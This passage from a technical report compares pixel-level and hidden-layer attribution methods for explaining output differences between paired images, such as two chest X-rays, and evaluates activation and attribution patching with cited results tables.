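Their alternative, FAME, applies the same procedure to a class's logit. It changes the pixels step by step to alter the logit, takes the absolute size of each pixel's total change, and blurs the result. They compared it with Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet photos by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how much the network's performance fell (higher is better):

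| Pixels removed | Grad-CAM | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.267 | 0.425 |
| 30% | 1.035 | 1.150 |
| 50% | 2.256 | 2.167 |

FAME is clearly better at finding the most important 10% of the pixels, but the advantage is gone by 50%. Its maps look noisy too without enough blurring. It is also much slower than Grad-CAM, taking 2,116 seconds instead of 366 for 700 pairs of faces.

FAME's classification maps show which pixels the procedure altered to change one image's score. They don't directly explain why the output changed between two scans, where the doctor wants to know which of the actual differences raised the score. Taking absolute values also removes the sign.

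For a pair, path averaging gives a more direct way of projecting one cell back to the pixels:

1. For every channel in the cell, store the average gradient from the hidden-layer calculation, and keep it fixed.
2. Multiply each channel's activation by its stored gradient and add up the products. Treat this sum as the output of a smaller network.
3. Run integrated gradients on that smaller network, from the first image's pixels to the second's.

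The sum changes by Σ (average gradient × activation difference), which is exactly the cell's share. By completeness, the pixel shares add up to the same number. They show where the cell's evidence came from without assuming that it lay in the pixels directly under the cell, but they bring back the pixel noise that the hidden layer had removed. This step probably makes most sense for the few cells with the largest shares, with the pixel shares summed over small blocks.

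### Choosing a layer

Grad-CAM's default, the last convolutional layer, isn't always the best choice. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) studied how attribution maps change with depth in a ResNet-18. Their maps highlight the parts of a training image that most affect its influence on the prediction for a test image. The maps became smoother in deeper layers, as expected from enlarging smaller grids. They highlighted the same object up to the second-to-last group of layers, which has a 14 by 14 grid, but in the last group the highlighted area spread well beyond the object. Bacha and George judged this by eye and used a different kind of attribution from Grad-CAM, so their result is a reason to try the layer before the last one, but it doesn't rule out the last.

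In the grid test with its connections intact, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* found that integrated gradients located the right photo poorly when applied at the pixels, but about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the last layer. Rao and colleagues point out that the task is much easier at a deep layer, because the method has to explain only the layers above it. It leaves unexplained how the earlier layers turned pixels into features, so the better result is weaker evidence for using a deep layer than it seems.

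Blurring the pixel maps also improved them considerably in the 2022 study, so some of the benefit of using a deeper layer may come from its coarser grid. A fair comparison would first add up the pixel shares within each cell of that grid.

For the X-rays, it is sensible to choose a layer by starting with the size of the smallest change that matters. If that change is about 16 pixels wide, a 14 by 14 grid is the coarsest that could show it in roughly one cell, and 28 by 28 would be safer. Layers that a skip connection bypasses are unsuitable, for the reason given in the first section. Of the remaining layers, deeper ones should need fewer steps for path averaging.

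It is better to choose the layer using other pairs, ideally edited images where the cause of the change is known. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* warns that people are tempted to adjust settings until a map matches what they expect, and the same temptation applies when choosing a layer.

The doctor can then compute the map at two or three neighbouring layers. With enough steps, each map adds up to the same 1.7, so she can compare the totals for a region such as the left lung. Suppose that region gets +1.6 on the 28 by 28 grid, +1.5 on the 14 by 14 grid and only +0.4 on the 7 by 7 grid. The last layer may have mixed information from the lung into cells elsewhere. Projecting that layer's largest cells back to the pixels would help check this. If the first two grids also disagree, she shouldn't rely on the location in either map until she has restored the March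 pixels in that region and run the network again.

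## Do hidden-layer differences outperform pixel methods on the same pairs?

Hidden-layer differences outperform pixel methods only sometimes, judging by what seems to be the only experiment that compares them directly. Eckstein and colleagues gave the same pairs of images to D-GC, which works on feature maps, and to several pixel methods, then scored all the maps in the same way. D-GC did best on two sets of synthetic shapes, but did worse than the best pixel methods on handwritten digits and microscope images.

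### How they made the pairs

They trained one cycle-GAN for each pair of classes. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and all the datasets together required 64 networks, each of which took about five days to train on one graphics card. They used a generated image only if the classifier gave its new class a probability of at least 80%. Because the generator could easily learn to leave an image unchanged, most of the changes it makes should matter to the class, and orientation, lighting and background should stay the same.

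There were four datasets:

- MNIST has handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels.
- Synapses has electron microscope images of contacts between neurons in the fruit fly brain, 128 by 128 pixels each. The classifier names which of six neurotransmitters the contact releases, which human experts can't do from the image.
- Disc-A has images with one to six triangles, and the classifier decides whether the number is odd or even.
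- Disc-B is the dataset described earlier, in which the classifier names the missing shape. Its images, like those of Disc-A, are 128 by 128 pixels.

### Scoring a map by pasting pixels

An attribution map ranks the parts of an image, and the score depends on how good that ranking is. Suppose the classifier gives a real image a 95% probability of being a seven and gives its counterfactual 5%. Eckstein and colleagues copy the highest-ranked part of the real image into the counterfactual and classify the hybrid. If copying 10% of the image raises the probability of a seven from 5% to 75%, the recovery is 0.70.

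They repeat this with larger and larger masks and plot the recovery against the fraction of the image copied. The DAC score is the area under that curve, averaged over images and class pairs. A random ranking scores about 0.5, because recovery rises roughly in proportion to the area copied. If recovery happened all at once, a score of 0.95 would mean that copying 5% of the image was enough, and 0.90 would mean 10%.

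The results for VGG-style classifiers were:

| Method | Works on | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-GC | Feature maps | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Paired DeepLIFT | Pixels | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Paired integrated gradients | Pixels | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Paired single gradient | Pixels | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Pixel difference alone | Pixels | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
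| Ordinary Grad-CAM | Feature maps | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary DeepLIFT | Pixels | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Random ranking | Neither | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Eckstein and colleagues tested five methods with and without the second image on four datasets, and the paired version did better in all 20 comparisons. Grad-CAM improved by between 0.15 and 0.52. Without the second image, it did worse than a random ranking on Synapses and Disc-A.

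Part of this gain comes from how the score is defined. Copying a pixel that is the same in both images changes nothing, and a paired pixel method gives such a pixel a share of zero, so it never wastes mask area on it. An ordinary map has no information about which pixels are the same. This advantage seems fair when the goal is to explain why two images get different answers, but it doesn't show that ordinary Grad-CAM is bad at the task it was designed for.

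Hidden-layer differences outperform pixel methods on some datasets but not others. D-GC trailed paired DeepLIFT by 0.11 on MNIST and 0.17 on Synapses, but led by 0.05 on Disc-A and 0.04 on Disc-B. The published table has no error bars, so the smaller gaps may not be meaningful.

D-GC also differs from paired DeepLIFT in method, not only in layer. It relies on one gradient, which saturation can distort, whereas DeepLIFT was designed to handle saturation. The fairest pixel counterpart is the paired single gradient, which applies the same rule as D-GC to pixels. On Synapses it scored 0.65, only 0.03 above D-GC, so most of the 0.17 gap probably comes from using a single gradient. Averaging gradients along a path at the hidden layer might close much of that gap, but Eckstein and colleagues didn't test this. On MNIST, however, the paired single gradient did nearly as well as DeepLIFT, so the layer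 seems to be the problem there.

### How much the grid matters

A coarse map has to copy whole cells, even if only a few pixels in each cell matter. Eckstein and colleagues also tested ResNets on MNIST and Disc-B, which makes it possible to compare grids of several sizes. (Their ResNets never learned to count triangles better than chance, so Disc-A is missing, and they didn't train one on Synapses.) If D-GC used the last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM usually does, the six results line up like this:

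| Network and dataset | Grid | One cell's share of the image | Paired single gradient on pixels | D-GC | D-GC's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, Disc-A | 16 × 16 | 0.4% | 0.88 | 0.95 | +0.07 |
| VGG, Disc-B | 16 × 16 | 0.4% | 0.91 | 0.95 | +0.04 |
| VGG, Synapses | 16 × 16 | 0.4% | 0.65 | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| ResNet, Disc-B | 8 × 8 | 1.6% | 0.98 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| VGG, MNIST | 7 × 7 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.73 | −0.09 |
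| ResNet, MNIST | 1 × 1 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.44 | −0.37 |

D-GC does worse as the cells get larger. The last row shouldn't count against hidden layers, because a map with one cell can't rank anything. That row's score of 0.44 is about what one would expect from a method that can only copy everything or nothing. An earlier layer of the same ResNet, with a 7 by 7 grid, would have been a more sensible choice.

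Disc-B is the most useful comparison because the task stays the same. D-GC led by 0.04 with the VGG network but trailed by 0.04 with the ResNet, whose cells cover four times the area. But the network changed along with the grid, and six results from different tasks aren't enough to establish the cause.

Another of their methods gives some support to the idea that resolution matters. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the coarse map by multiplying it by a pixel-level map that keeps only positive gradients. With VGG networks, sharpening D-GC this way raised its score from 0.73 to 0.78 on MNIST and from 0.62 to 0.65 on Synapses. On the shapes, it lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.79 on Disc-A and from 0.95 to 0.88 on Disc-B. A triangle in Disc-A is about 26 to 51 pixels wide, much wider than the strokes of a digit, so it spans several cells, and a solid patch over it is probably better for copying than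 a detailed outline.

Another possible handicap is that a deep cell need not lie over the pixels that changed. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared images with matched versions from which they had removed a visual cue, such as an object beside a car. At each layer l they measured the size of the activation difference at every position u, and computed

locality = (sum of ‖δₗ(u)‖ over the edited area) / (sum of ‖δₗ(u)‖ over all positions).

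This fraction fell with depth across several datasets and architectures. A deep map might therefore correctly show which cells contain the change but still highlight the wrong pixels. This would lower the DAC score, because the mask would copy areas where the two images hardly differ.

The fraction counts every difference, including those that have no effect on later layers, so it doesn't show how far the shares spread. The fraction also depends on the size of the edit. In Waterbirds, one of the main datasets, the cue is the whole background, so most positions are already inside the edited area.

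### Plain subtraction as a control

The result for the pixel difference alone is perhaps the one that counts most against every attribution method in the table. The pixel difference needs no gradient or classifier, yet it equals the best score on MNIST and the best pixel method on the two shape datasets. With the ResNets, it got the highest score on MNIST (0.83) and tied for the highest on Disc-B (0.98).

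Eckstein and colleagues explain that the generator often makes minimal changes, so the difference between the two images is already an accurate map. An attribution method can therefore add little on these datasets.

Synapses is harder because the generator changes more than it needs to. The plain difference scored 0.63. Weighting each difference by its effect on the output clearly helped, with paired integrated gradients scoring 0.75 and paired DeepLIFT 0.79. D-GC, the hidden-layer method, scored 0.62, so it was no better than subtraction on the only real-world images that were hard to explain by subtraction.

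No generator kept the exposure and the patient's position constant between the March and September X-rays, so plain subtraction would probably do much worse on them than on these four datasets. A hidden layer might do better on the X-rays than it does here, because its filters can cancel a change in exposure before it reaches the map. The four datasets barely test this, since the cycle-GAN is meant to keep such distractors fixed. A better test could brighten or slightly shift one image in each pair before computing the maps, then check which method's ranking deteriorates least.

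### What the pasted images can't settle

Eckstein and colleagues discard every failed translation. This doesn't obviously favour any one method, because all the methods are tested on the same remaining pairs. But those pairs may be the ones with the clearest differences, and the methods may rank differently on subtle ones. Eckstein and colleagues also point out that generators can collapse to producing only a few typical kinds of image, in which case the pairs wouldn't include class differences that appear only in unusual images.

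Pasting can give the classifier a hybrid unlike anything in its training data, such as half a triangle or a digit with a seam through it. If the probability of "seven" recovers, the pasted region may contain the evidence the classifier used in the original image, or the seam may happen to look like part of a seven. Pasting still has an advantage over older tests, which fill the removed area with a blank or blurred patch, because both parts of the hybrid come from realistic images that are already aligned.

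To reduce seams, Eckstein and colleagues fill small gaps in each mask using a 10-pixel window, then blur the result with a standard deviation of 11 pixels. The DAC score therefore compares processed masks, and the original maps might rank differently. Filling gaps turns a speckled pixel map into solid regions, which removes one of the main practical disadvantages of pixel methods. The blur is wider than one of D-GC's 8-pixel cells in the VGG networks, so it partly hides the finer resolution of the pixel maps. If they used the same blur for MNIST, it would spread each mask over much of the 28-pixel image.

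*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also gives reason for caution about insertion tests, which add an image's highest-ranked pixels step by step and measure how quickly the classifier's confidence rises. A method that optimises its map directly for this test can get a leading score while the network reaches the answer through internal computations that the unaltered image doesn't support. The paper proposes checking the internals as well, by comparing the activations with those from the original image and by removing the parts of the computation that the original relied on.

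D-GC and its competitors don't optimise for the DAC score, so they are less exposed to this problem. It matters more when someone uses the score to pick the best of many masks. The equivalent check for a hybrid image would be whether its activations resemble those of the real image or those of neither image in the pair.

The score also depends only on how a method ranks places. A method could get every sign wrong, or report shares ten times too large, and still receive the same score, so these results don't show that the shares are numerically accurate.

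A fairer test of the layer would sum the pixel shares within each cell of D-GC's grid before building the masks, and would use the same kind of gradient for both methods. It could use the translated images, trained classifiers and attribution results on the project page *DAPI*, which come from a later version of the study, *Discriminative Attribution from Paired Images*. That version adds horses and zebras, apples and oranges, and summer and winter scenes. It also adds a comparison with a method by Goyal and colleagues, which searches two real images for regions whose features change the classification when swapped. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the fairer test.

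### From masks to real synapses

When the same group later studied neurotransmitters in depth, they used a pixel method. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, made their masks with paired DeepLIFT, which had the highest score on Synapses. Ordinary attribution maps had highlighted areas too large and variable to interpret.

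The researchers compared real images with their counterfactuals and found at least one visible difference between each pair of transmitters. They kept a difference only if it appeared when translating in both directions. For instance, turning a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine synapse brightened the cleft, the narrow gap between the neurons, and the reverse translation darkened it.

They then checked three of the transmitters on 222 original images, with annotators who didn't know the predicted class. Acetylcholine synapses did have brighter clefts than glutamate and GABA synapses. Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles (the small sacs that hold the transmitter) than GABA synapses. They also had a darker T-bar (a structure at the release site) than acetylcholine synapses. The evidence for vesicle size is a little weaker than its p-value of at most 0.001 suggests, because the test treats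 vesicles from one synapse as independent.

This check doesn't use pasted images, so it complements the DAC score. It shows that the pairs revealed differences that exist in real synapses. But a careful observer might have noticed the same differences in the generated images without a mask, so the check supports the use of pairs more strongly than the choice of attribution method. Some changes in vesicle diameter were smaller than a pixel. An 8-pixel cell might register such a change, but it couldn't show which vesicle had grown.

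The group's later method, QuAC, also uses pixels in its published example. Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?* describes a paired version of integrated gradients. QuAC replaces the cycle-GAN with a StarGAN, a generator that handles several classes. It copies parts of the generated image into the real one, the reverse of the earlier method. For each attribution method, it tries 100 thresholds to find the smallest mask with the largest effect. In one example, the generator had needlessly altered a membrane, and the mask excluded that change.

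The group also used QuAC to investigate why the classifier kept labelling Kenyon cells, neurons involved in smell, as dopamine cells, although biologists know that they release acetylcholine. The researchers translated these images from dopamine to acetylcholine and examined 100 high-scoring results. Several changes recurred, including three that they had already found between correctly classified dopamine and acetylcholine synapses. The Kenyon cells apparently look like dopamine cells, at least compared with the training images. This kind of explanation can work even when the classifier is wrong, but because the group picked the examples by score, it may not cover weaker or more complicated cases.

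### Comparing with a group instead of a partner

DiffCAM also compares feature maps, but it uses a group of reference images. Li and colleagues usually take the group from all the other classes. For ImageNet, which has many classes, they use the 100 most similar mean features. To explain why an image is not some other digit or bird, they use images of that other class. The group can also come from the image's own class. When a classifier mistook handwritten zeros for other digits, mostly sixes, comparing them with ordinary zeros highlighted breaks in the loop and stray curves.

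DiffCAM's weights, S⁻¹(z − μ), in effect divide the image's difference from the group's mean by the variation S within the group. Suppose a patient differs from a group of healthy patients by 4 in one channel, whose variance is 16, and by 1 in another, whose variance is 0.25. If the channels are uncorrelated, the weights are in the ratio

4/16 : 1/0.25 = 0.25 : 4.

The smaller difference gets 16 times the weight because healthy patients hardly vary in that channel. This weighting helps find what is unusual about a patient.

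With a single reference image there is no variation to measure, so S is zero and has no inverse. Li and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to keep the calculation stable. The weights then become (z − μ)/λ, which is the difference in each channel's average activation divided by λ. DiffCAM therefore chooses its weights by plain subtraction in this case, and the metal marker from the earlier example would again get a large weight.

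When comparing a pair, DiffCAM also misses anything that has disappeared from the target image, like the removed disks in the earlier example, because it multiplies the weights by the target's feature maps alone.

Even a perfect comparison with a group would not answer the doctor's question, because the unchanged scar may be the most unusual thing in the image compared with healthy patients.

Attributions can be averaged over many references and still add up to a difference in output. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, applies integrated gradients to pixels with a generated counterfactual as the baseline. In an extended version, it generates 50 counterfactuals for one image and averages the attributions. Each set of attributions adds up to the output change for its own pair, so the average adds up to the image's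 output minus the mean output of the 50 counterfactuals. The same averaging would work at a hidden layer. It makes sense if the generator's choice of counterfactual is arbitrary, but a follow-up scan already has a natural reference in the earlier scan.

### DiffCAM on chest X-rays

Li and colleagues did compare hidden-layer and pixel methods on identical images, though not on pairs. They trained an Inception-v3 classifier on two chest X-ray datasets and checked how well each map matched the areas that people had marked as abnormal. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the map ranks marked pixels above unmarked ones:

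| Method | Works on | Pneumonia | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCAM | Feature maps | 0.492 | 0.093 |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps | 0.467 | 0.076 |
| LayerCAM | Feature maps | 0.366 | 0.071 |
| Score-CAM | Feature maps | 0.328 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | Pixels | 0.317 | 0.063 |
| Guided backpropagation | Pixels | 0.174 | 0.072 |

For pneumonia, all four hidden-layer methods beat both pixel methods, although Score-CAM barely beats integrated gradients. Score-CAM weights each feature map by using it to mask the image and measuring the effect. The choice among hidden-layer methods matters about as much as the choice between a hidden-layer method and a pixel method. For a collapsed lung, every method scores low.

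The pneumonia scores measure agreement with radiologists more than agreement with the network. The labels are rectangular boxes, which favour broad, smooth maps. A pixel method that correctly picked out a few decisive edges inside the box would score badly because it would leave most of the box unmarked. A map that correctly showed evidence outside the box would also score lower, as with the boat recognised from the water around it.

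DiffCAM's results elsewhere are less striking. On 500 ImageNet photos, its overlap with the boxes around objects was almost the same as LayerCAM's (0.534 against 0.535 with ResNet-50, and 0.583 for both with Inception-v3). Li and colleagues also ran a more direct test of what the network uses, replacing the highest-ranked 25%, 50% and 75% of pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photos with values estimated from neighbouring pixels. They describe DiffCAM as competitive with the other methods on this test but don't claim it is better.

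## How accurate are the attributions when activations are actually swapped?

Pasting pixels tests whether a method ranks the right places first, but not whether its attribution values are accurate. Activation patching tests the values more directly by copying an activation from one run of the network into the other and measuring how much the output changes. Researchers have mostly used it on language models, where several studies have compared the measured effects with gradient-based estimates, which take less compute.

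### Swapping in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure step by step. For the two X-rays, it looks like this:

1. Run the network on the September scan and save its activations.
2. Run the network on the March scan, but overwrite one chosen activation with its saved September value.
3. Let the later layers compute the output as usual.
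4. Subtract the ordinary March output from the new one. The result is the measured effect of that swap.
5. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

The swapped part can be a single number, a cell with all its channels, a whole region or an attention head. If copying the September activations for the left lung into the March run moves the March logit from −0.8 to +0.7, the measured effect is 1.5, which is most of the doctor's 1.7.

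The swap can also go the other way, copying March activations into the September run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the input that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other "corrupted". Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the activations they replace. If the doctor wants to explain the high score in September, copying activations from September to March is denoising.

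These two tests can give very different answers. In the three toy networks from the section on path averaging, u and v both go from 0 to 1 and the output rises by 1. The effects for v are the same as those for u:

| Output | Denoising: copy the new u into the first run | Noising: copy the old u into the second run |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, u + v) | +1 | 0 |
| (u + v)/2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| u × v | 0 | −1 |

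Noising has no effect in the first network, where either activation is enough, and denoising has no effect in the last, where both are necessary. Running both tests distinguishes the three networks, which the straight-line shares of 0.5 and 0.5 could not do.

Language models have this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable certain attention heads, "backup" heads that normally have little effect partly compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A head that normally raises a logit by 1 would then seem to contribute only 0.3.

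### Why single swaps need not add up

If all the information from the input passes through the chosen layer, swapping all of its activations at once reproduces the output change exactly. Swapping them one at a time doesn't account for interactions between them, so the individual effects may not add up to that change. In the earlier example, where a network multiplies x by y and its output rises by 5, the individual effects add up to a rise of 3 when denoising and a drop of 7 when noising.

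The straight-line shares add up to 5 because they include the interaction. x's share of 2 includes part of that interaction, so it isn't wrong just because swapping x alone has an effect of 1. The studies below all treat the effect of a single swap as the truth, so their error rates don't directly apply to shares that are meant to add up to the full difference in output.

Swaps in different layers can also count the same effect twice. If component A affects the output only through a later component B, swapping either one may produce the whole change. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Copying in the neuron's clean activation alone restores the answer, because that activation already includes the head's contribution. Copying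 in only the head's activation does nothing if the other prompt lacks the word "Peace". Researchers separate these cases with path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. The doctor can avoid double counting by making all her swaps at one layer.

### Swapping cells between two images

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal et al., 2019) uses swaps to produce the explanation itself. It starts with a query image that the network assigns to one class and a "distractor" image that the network assigns to another, then copies cells from the distractor's feature maps into the query's until the network changes its answer. Each cell contains all the channels at one position. At each step, an exhaustive search tries every pair of positions and picks the swap that most increases the log probability of the distractor's class.

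A cell can therefore move to a different position, so the two images don't have to line up. For example, the beak in one bird photo can replace the beak in another even if the birds face different ways. This would also help with the patient who stood 8 pixels further to the right. But on a 14 by 14 grid there are 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs of positions to try, compared with 196 when every cell stays in place.

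The freedom to move cells also allows nonsensical swaps, such as replacing a wing with a head. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) adds a term to the search that favours cells showing the same part of the object. Eckstein and colleagues also object that copying features between two real images can create more artefacts than using a generated counterfactual, which is already aligned.

The search finds a small set of changes that is enough to flip the class. It doesn't divide the output change among the cells, and because it stops once the class flips, it can miss later cells that would have had the same effect. It is closest to denoising applied to several cells in turn.

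### A matched pair of prompts

Most of the accuracy tests use language models and a task called indirect object identification. One prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives a matched prompt whose right next word is "John". The output can be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", or the log probability of "Mary".

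Only one word differs between the prompts, so the pair is well suited to finding the parts of the network that track who is giving the drink. It can't identify parts that respond equally to both prompts, such as those that recognise that a name should come next. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" would test something different, because neither of the first two names would then appear twice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, treat this dependence on the chosen pair as a weakness and instead look for shared patterns in the gradients of paraphrased prompts. The dependence is mostly an advantage for the doctor, because she wants to explain one particular pair.

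GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers often use for such tests, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so measuring every head takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces these runs with two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses the same first-order rule as before, multiplying the gradient by the activation difference, and takes the gradient in the run that receives the swap.

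*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extends the estimate from components to the connections between them, called edges. The method ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects and keeps the top ones as a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. GPT-2 has 32,491 edges in one common way of counting, so measuring each one would be slow.

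Syed and colleagues point out that the gradient-based estimate fails if the output is a distance from the unpatched model's predictions. This distance is zero before any swap and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Every estimate is then zero too, whatever the real effects are. Using a logit or a difference between logits as the output avoids this problem.

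### An early test with mixed results

Syed and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects on a small language model that completes documentation for Python functions. The estimates explained 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects.

That interpretation seems too strong. If two sets of numbers have the same spread and R² is 0.27, the slope is √0.27, or 0.52, even if neither set is larger overall. The slope mostly reflects the weak correlation. The evidence of overestimation is better for a few outliers. When one of these activations was moved gradually towards its value in the other run, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the start exaggerated the total change.

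Despite the weak correlation, the estimates were good at finding circuits. On two of three tasks, they were better than ACDC, a method that prunes edges by activation patching, at recovering the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC did better on the third. Inaccurate estimates can still be used to find a circuit if they fall on the right side of the threshold that separates the edges that matter from the many that don't. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25.

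Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are themselves imperfect. Good circuit discovery also isn't enough for a doctor who reads "+1.5 from the left lung", because she needs the number to be roughly right.

### What the straight-line estimate leaves out

The most detailed account of the error comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Suppose a component's activations change by δ, and let M be the output as a function of these activations, with everything else in the run held fixed. The difference between the measured and the estimated effect is

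error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describe how the gradient changes as the activations change. The first term corrects for a gradient that changes at a constant rate. The remainder accounts for changes in that rate and is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how quickly the second derivatives change between the two activations. Halving δ therefore cuts the first term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

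The reliability score compares the first term with the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimated effect|).

If R is close to 0, the curvature hardly matters. If R is around 1, the missing term is about as large as the estimate, so including it could double the estimate or cancel it.

The obvious correction is to add ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, where H is the Hessian. This requires only the product Hδ, so the program doesn't have to write out H, which would have 161 billion entries for the 401,408 activations in the VGG16 layer. It computes the gradient, takes the dot product with δ, and then differentiates the result with one extra backward pass to get Hδ.

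For large changes, the correction can make things worse. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and a new correction at the start of each one. The bound on the remainder then shrinks by a factor of K². A component with the output M(a) = 1 − e⁻ᵃ shows both cases:

| Change in a | True effect | Gradient × difference | R | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
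|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.98 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 0.86 |

One correction removes most of the error for the small change. For the large change, it overshoots so far that the corrected estimate has the wrong sign, because the correction relies on the curvature at the start, and the curve levels off long before a reaches 4.

A remedy that needs less computation is to take the gradient at the midpoint. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that midpoint gradients are closer to the measured effect than gradients at the starting point. On what the paper calls mirrored sets, the starting-point error is about −2 times the midpoint error, to leading order. For gently curved functions, the error of the endpoint average is also about −2 times the midpoint error. In the first row of the table, the midpoint gives 0.607, an error of +0.025, and the endpoint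 average gives 0.684, an error of −0.052.

### Own curvature or shared curvature

There is a complication in how Zhang and Wang make the correction cheap. Their formula is for swapping one component alone. But their appendix describes calculating a single Hessian-vector product for all components together and then reading off each one's part. For component i, that part is

½ δᵢ × (Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + ...),

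which includes half of every interaction with other components. A single swap involves only the term with Hᵢᵢ, the component's own curvature.

In the multiplication example, the plain estimates of 1 and 2 are already the exact effects of single swaps. Adding the shared product raises them to 2 and 3, which are wrong as predictions of single swaps but are exactly the straight-line shares. The shared correction is therefore arguably better for a doctor who wants complete shares. It gives the same result as path averaging whenever the network above the layer is quadratic.

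The distinction also affects how the methods compare in speed. Zhang and Wang say that path averaging, with each head moved separately, takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for their one-step correction. Moving all the heads together takes only one pass per step, whatever the size of the model, but it measures shares instead of single effects. If the correction uses the shared product, it also measures shares, so it should be compared with moving the heads together, and its speed advantage is much smaller.

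### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang's main measure is the top-5 relative error. They take the five components with the largest measured effects, average the absolute errors of the estimates for those five, and divide by the range of all the measured effects. If the measured effects run from −0.5 to 1.5 and the five estimates are off by 0.2 on average, the error is 0.2/2, or 10%.

The results below are for attention heads. In the factual task, the model completes a fact, and the second prompt replaces one token with a random one. Path averaging moves one head at a time, in ten steps, and needs as many backward passes as the five-step correction.

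| Model and task | Gradient × difference | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Path averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | Not run |

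The correction works very well for GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, much like the second row of the toy example, and five steps bring it slightly below the uncorrected error. Zhang and Wang ran the five-step correction and path averaging with equal compute on nine tasks. The correction won on two and tied on the other seven, so there is little reason to prefer the correction on accuracy alone.

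With enough steps, moving one head along a straight line should give exactly the measured effect, by the same argument that proves completeness. Yet on Pythia-410M, path averaging had an error of 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Something other than the number of steps probably causes most of this error, and Zhang and Wang don't identify it. The same may be true of the factual tasks, where every method's error stays above 40% on Gemma. Both methods may therefore be only partial repairs.

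In GPT-2, the plain estimate understated the effect of an important attention head, L4H11 (layer 4, head 11). This head detects repeated words, which matters in a task about which name appears twice. Its measured effect was 0.765, the 7th largest of the 144 heads. The plain estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so anyone who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, though it recovered only 39% of the missing effect. L4H11 seems to be an exception, since the plain estimates found 95% of the 20 most important heads.

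Its reliability score was 1.32, which correctly marked it as doubtful. The score was less useful on Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates above the threshold were that far off. These false alarms are acceptable if the next step is to measure the doubtful cases.

Errors also depend on what is swapped. Across all components and prompts, the median relative error was about 5% for GPT-2's attention heads but 42% for its residual stream, the running total that all later layers take as input. A head adds only a small amount to that total, while swapping the residual stream at a position changes everything later layers receive from that position. The residual stream is the closest equivalent to a full cut through the network, so 42% is the more relevant figure for comparing whole feature maps. The one-step correction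 reduced this error to 14%.

The choice of output made a smaller difference. For neurons in one layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 33% for a raw logit, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for a probability or log probability. The lower error for logits is another modest reason to explain them.

### Which part of the network causes the error

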